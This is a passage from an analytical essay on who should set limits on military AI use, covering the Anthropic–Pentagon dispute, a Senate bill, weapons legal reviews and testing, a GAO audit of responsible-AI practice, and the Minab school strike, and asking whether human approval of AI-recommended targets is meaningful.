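An elected government answers to voters, courts and the legislature for how it fights, but the company executives who set a model's usage policy don't. In a ruling quoted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority of the Washington appeals court held that "the President and the Secretary of War" must decide how to balance the competing risks. Voters who dislike the balance they choose can vote against it.

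A modern operation depends on many suppliers. If each one added its own moral conditions, planners would have to check a strike against many private contracts, some of which might conflict. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Soldiers who have trained with a tool may depend on it by the time the supplier objects. Another supplier's values could also be worse than Anthropic's. A supplier might refuse to help defend an ally because its owner has investments in the country attacking it, and many people who supported Anthropic would then want the government to prevail.

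A promise to use a model only lawfully may add little to what the government has already decided to do, because many limits on military AI are policies that the department can change, and the department's own lawyers usually decide what the law permits. Voters can't punish a use they never hear about, and the foreigners affected can't vote.

### The case for the supplier

Makers of dangerous products are ordinarily free to say what those products are unfit for. An engineer who knows that a bridge can't carry tanks should refuse to certify it for tanks, even if a general asks. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, and it based one of its two bans mainly on that knowledge. It based the other on conscience. Liberal societies generally let people decline to take part in what they think is wrong, such as a printer who turns down a pamphlet he objects to.

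A refusal also leaves the government free to buy another model, pay someone to build one, or ask the legislature for the power to compel compliance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said there were many. Neither court held that the Pentagon must buy a model whose limits it dislikes. Much of the legal fight was about what the government may do beyond declining to buy. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If so, engineers who find a fault may hesitate to mention it.

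This argument weakens as the number of suppliers falls. If only two or three companies could build the best models and all of them refused the same use, they would in effect be making defence policy. The right to refuse also leaves each supplier free to accept, so it does not ensure that any limit will survive competition for contracts.

### Leaving it to the legislature

A statute would avoid some of these problems. It would bind the department whichever model it used, suppliers would have less to gain by offering looser limits than their competitors, and a new secretary could not cancel it with a memorandum. Legislators would also have to vote on the limits in public. Fudan University similarly proposes graded rules set outside both the companies and the military, with review before use, records during use and accountability afterwards.

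Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced one such proposal on 2 June 2026. S.4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), lists "high-consequence" uses of AI, including nuclear targeting, support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, cyber operations outside the department's own systems, and certain analysis of people inside the United States. Before the military could deploy such a system, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that the department had done the necessary work. That includes:

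- Realistic testing, against an adversary where feasible.
- A legal and policy review.
- A written account of known limitations and ways the system fails.
- Procedures for operators to override it or shut it down.
- Records good enough for a later investigation.

The department would also have to tell the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a new category of these systems, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

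Under these rules, testers would have examined Anthropic's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, instead of two executives clashing over it. An official would have had to sign a document listing Claude's known failures. But the official could still have approved the weapon, because this part of the bill mostly regulates how the department decides. That official might have been Michael, who held one of the eligible ranks while negotiating with Anthropic.

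Legislatures have their own failings. They are slow, and a model can be obsolete before a committee finishes considering rules for it. A majority frightened by an attack may vote for looser limits than a cautious company would accept. A statute also can't easily change values a model acquired in training, such as a tendency to give one country more aggressive advice than another, because nobody wrote them down for legislators to amend. Even a good law would leave open whether the government may force an unwilling company to help it do what the law allows. S.4656 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and like Schiff's bill, it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends.

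## How can anyone tell whether a system keeps to its stated values?

To check whether a weapon spares the people its makers promised to spare, a state can have lawyers review it before buying it, test it before fielding it, monitor it in use, and investigate when it kills people it shouldn't have. Gillibrand's bill would require a signed statement that a weapon has passed its tests and reviews, but such a statement doesn't prove that the weapon keeps to those promises.

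All of these checks measure accuracy more easily than values. Accuracy is how often a system gets the facts right, such as whether a truck is military. Its values show in how it acts on those facts and which mistakes it risks to avoid others. Suppose two drones each examine 100 military trucks and 900 civilian ones.

| | Military trucks missed | Civilian trucks wrongly flagged | Correct overall |
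|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 10 | 50 | 94% |
| Drone B | 50 | 10 | 94% |

The drones are equally accurate, but Drone A puts five times as many civilian drivers in danger. A test report that gave only the 94% accuracy figure would not show this difference.

### Legal review

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether the law would forbid the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its own weapons since 1974.

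For the truck-hunting drone, the answer depends partly on how often it mistakes civilian trucks for military ones where the army plans to use it, so the lawyers need test results. They also need to know when to repeat the review. A rifle stays the same for decades, but the January 2026 strategy calls for suppliers to deliver new AI models within 30 days of release, and each model may make different mistakes. A government can also argue that decision-support software needs no review because it strikes nothing itself and so isn't a weapon.

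An Article 36 review can stop a weapon that nobody could use lawfully, but it reveals little about whether a weapon keeps to values stricter than the law. Drones A and B might both pass, even in a country that promises to take unusual care to protect civilians. Article 36 also doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so citizens and allies usually have to take the result on trust.

### Testing for more than accuracy

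A tester can check a value only if somebody has turned it into a requirement. If the contract for the truck-hunting drone sets a required detection rate but no limit on how many civilian trucks it can wrongly flag, Drone A will pass and Drone B may fail.

American weapons normally go through developmental tests, which help engineers improve the design, and then operational tests under realistic conditions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) notes that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office overseeing operational tests to drop any function not required by statute and to cut civilian staff. A November memorandum called for less test oversight. A study note from the Royal Australian Air Force cites experts who warn that the Pentagon lacks the staff and facilities to verify fast-changing AI independently.

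DARPA tried to make values easier to test with a programme called ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. In 2024 it hired several teams, including the arms maker Lockheed Martin and a smaller firm, CoVar. Their task was to find ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it, not to build weapons. The plan was to simulate many versions of a scenario and make them gradually harder. CoVar proposed to represent each scenario and the commander's intent as a network of linked facts, and to use that network to rate the scenario's ethical difficulty.

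For the truck-hunting drone, the easiest test might be a lone rocket truck in an empty desert. Harder tests could add a farmhouse, then a school bus, then a broken radio link and a driver who may be trying to surrender. Unlike a single pass mark, separate results for each test could show that the drone behaved acceptably until the link broke, so a commander would know not to send it where the enemy jams radios.

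Someone would still have to decide which scene is harder and what behaviour is acceptable in it. A country under rocket fire might give the drone a good score for attacking near the farmhouse, while its ally might call the same behaviour a failure. The benchmark would therefore reflect the values of whoever made those decisions. DARPA's 2024 announcements included no scores for real systems, and it is unclear whether the programme still influences testing. DARPA took its guidelines from the 2022 Pathway, and the January 2026 strategy has since redefined responsible AI.

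### Ten projects under audit

In October 2026, GAO published a review of how far the department had applied its responsible AI tenets to its projects. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO surveyed ten officials, each about one project. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance data and support tactical decisions.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets. But four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment. That could be a good sign, since a team that has found no risks may not have looked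 for them.

The four projects may not have broken any binding rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, although the department had signalled that its staff should implement them. Some projects were still at an early stage and could add requirements later. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports more starkly that none of the four had requirements that matched the tenets. Engineers on a project without such requirements may still be careful, but testers would have no agreed standard to check their work against.

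Ten projects are too few to show how common the problem is, and GAO chose them rather than drawing them at random. Even in a random sample, four in ten would be compatible with anything from about 12% to 74% of all projects having the problem. The answers also came from people describing their own work, who had some reason to be generous. Still, the survey shows that not every project builds the tenets into its requirements, and it makes it less likely that such failures are rare. If only one project in 20 had the problem, a random sample of ten would include four or more of them about once in a thousand draws.

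The department's Responsible AI Division helps teach project staff about the tenets. It received permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026 (also reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). GAO found that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Three people can't closely follow 378 uses of AI. The same staff who assess AI systems are also responsible, according to officials, for speeding up adoption and streamlining policy barriers.

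GAO recommended that the chief digital and AI officer address the staff shortage and define the roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule of the forum where offices resolve responsible AI problems. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had not implemented them by 22 October, only eight days after publication. Neither would directly make the four projects change their requirements. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI issues.

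Britain has produced weaker evidence of the same kind. In December 2023 *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee report on AI in weapon systems, concluded that the government had not lived up to its aspiration to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". The committee questioned ministers, officers and researchers but did not survey individual projects, so its report can't show how many British systems have requirements that match the ministry's principles. The report also predates JSP 936, which made ethical risk assessments compulsory, so an audit of British projects today might find something quite different.

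### Watching the system and its users

Once a system is in use, an army can record its error rate in each region, how long operators look at each recommendation and how often they reject one. Unlike tests before fielding, these records show how people behave when they are tired, frightened or under orders to hurry.

Records of operators' decisions can mislead. If operators never reject a recommendation, the software may be excellent, or nobody may be reading what it recommends. Supervisors could find out by adding false recommendations to an exercise, such as one that labels a clinic as a barracks, and counting how many the operators catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

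Monitoring also has to include what happened on the ground. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), civilian-casualty researcher Larry Lewis says the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. He adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. GAO's finding about requirements fits his complaint.

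### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab, on the first day of the war with Iran, is the most important recent test of whether an investigation can reveal what went wrong. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children. American forces used Maven in the opening attacks. Unnamed American officials have confirmed to several news organisations that the United States was involved in the school strike.

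Most of what outsiders know about the AI's role comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, the military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

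Palantir, which makes Maven, answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. If both accounts are right, the staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide. A test of how well Maven finds objects in pictures would not have exposed this. The law and American policy both imposed a duty to verify targets, but people on each side could believe that it was somebody else's job.

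Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports on the same Bloomberg investigation and lists staffing cuts as another cause. The headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has published no finding that blames AI, and the officials listed AI as one cause among several. O'Connor reports that former officials think AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

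Maven reportedly recommended the site, but it remains unclear whether it used new evidence or passed on an old entry, and whether anyone looked at a recent picture before approving the attack. Common Dreams reports that Democratic members of Congress led by Sara Jacobs asked Hegseth in March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that the inquiry began in March and that lawmakers demanded its findings in July. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a separate review of the intelligence. By 26 November, the Pentagon still had not released the inquiry's findings.

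An investigation can reveal more about values than any other check because it can establish what people knew, what they chose to ignore and what they changed afterwards. An unpublished investigation may still lead the Pentagon to fix its databases, but it gives outsiders no way to confirm that it has done so.

### Did a person really decide?

The military says that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote during the war that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote this alongside his claim that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* adds that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it, and Army doctrine makes commanders the final authority on targets. Retired generals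 also defend this division of labour. Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people, and David Deptula distinguished between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

Doctrine shows who has the authority to decide, but not how much of the decision that person actually makes. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* argues that AI should not replace human assessments of proportionality, but it calls the Army's doctrine for using AI in targeting underdeveloped.

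At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks, and witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. According to Oliverio, they meant both decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. This was apparently the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), where Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, was a witness. Feldstein later told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target and that mistakes will follow. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety auditor quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, doubts that people double-checking an AI model's work can catch every mistake.

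The pace of targeting supports these concerns. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'* cites an Army statement that the service had identified 55 targets a day with AI and could identify 5,000 a day with better tools. If 100 people each spent ten hours a day reviewing targets, each of 55 targets would get about 18 hours of work, while each of 5,000 would get 12 minutes.

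Twelve minutes is not enough to discover that a building has changed use since someone last checked its file, though it may be plenty for a tank in a field. But haste on the day may not have been the main failure in Minab. Planners usually prepare targets for the start of a war in advance, and if the reports are right, the correct information had been in an American system for about seven years.

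The most direct evidence that human approval can be a formality comes from Gaza. One of the unnamed Israeli officers who described Lavender to +972 and Local Call said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The magazine reported that the main check was whether the target was a man. The Israeli military denied this and said its analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't verify either account without records of how long the officers looked at each file and how many targets they rejected.

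An approval reflects a person's values only if they would have refused had the facts been different, and if they had a realistic chance to learn the facts. By that standard, an officer who spends 20 seconds checking for a man's voice is mostly recording the software's decision. The Minab strike is harder to judge. The people who approved it would probably have refused if they had known about the school, so they may well have held the stated values. But if nobody looked at a current picture, they only repeated the judgement of whoever had labelled the site years before.

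### Do checks cost lives?

Supporters of faster delivery argue that soldiers have to fight without a useful system for as long as it is in review. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants policymakers to give autonomous weapons urgent attention, accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy because AI can help a force observe and act faster than its enemy.

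The argument can be put as a comparison. Let *s* be the lives a system would save each month, *d* the months of delay, *p* the chance that a check finds a serious fault, and *h* the number of people that fault would otherwise kill. The check saves more lives than it costs when:

*p* × *h* > *s* × *d*

Suppose a system would save four lives a month, and a review delays it by three months, so 12 people die whom it would have saved. If a fault could kill 150 people, the review is worth the delay as long as it has more than an 8% chance of finding and fixing that fault. This calculation counts soldiers and foreign civilians equally, though a government might not. Neither side of the debate over reviews has published real figures for these quantities, so any claim that reviews save or lose lives overall is a guess.

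GAO found in 2025 that 79 major American weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. It traces many of these delays to unrealistic plans that testing exposes, although programme managers often blame the problems testing uncovers. Removing the test would deliver the weapon sooner, but with the fault still in it. Not every review is justified, since a committee can spend months on a form without finding anything, and GAO recommends involving testers earlier and testing in short cycles.

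Wilkins's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* reports that critics of the military's rush into AI, such as the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warn that untested systems could cause excessive civilian harm. Stated values can matter even when nobody checks them, because a conscientious engineer may follow a principle without an auditor. But under a tight deadline, a team will usually finish the features that someone is going to test and postpone the others. Without checks, outsiders also can't tell a department that follows its principles from one that only publishes them.

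Some checks can be quick. Testers can run each new model through the same few thousand scenes overnight and compare its mistakes with the old model's. Agreeing on what counts as a pass takes longer, but officials can do that while the supplier is still building the system.
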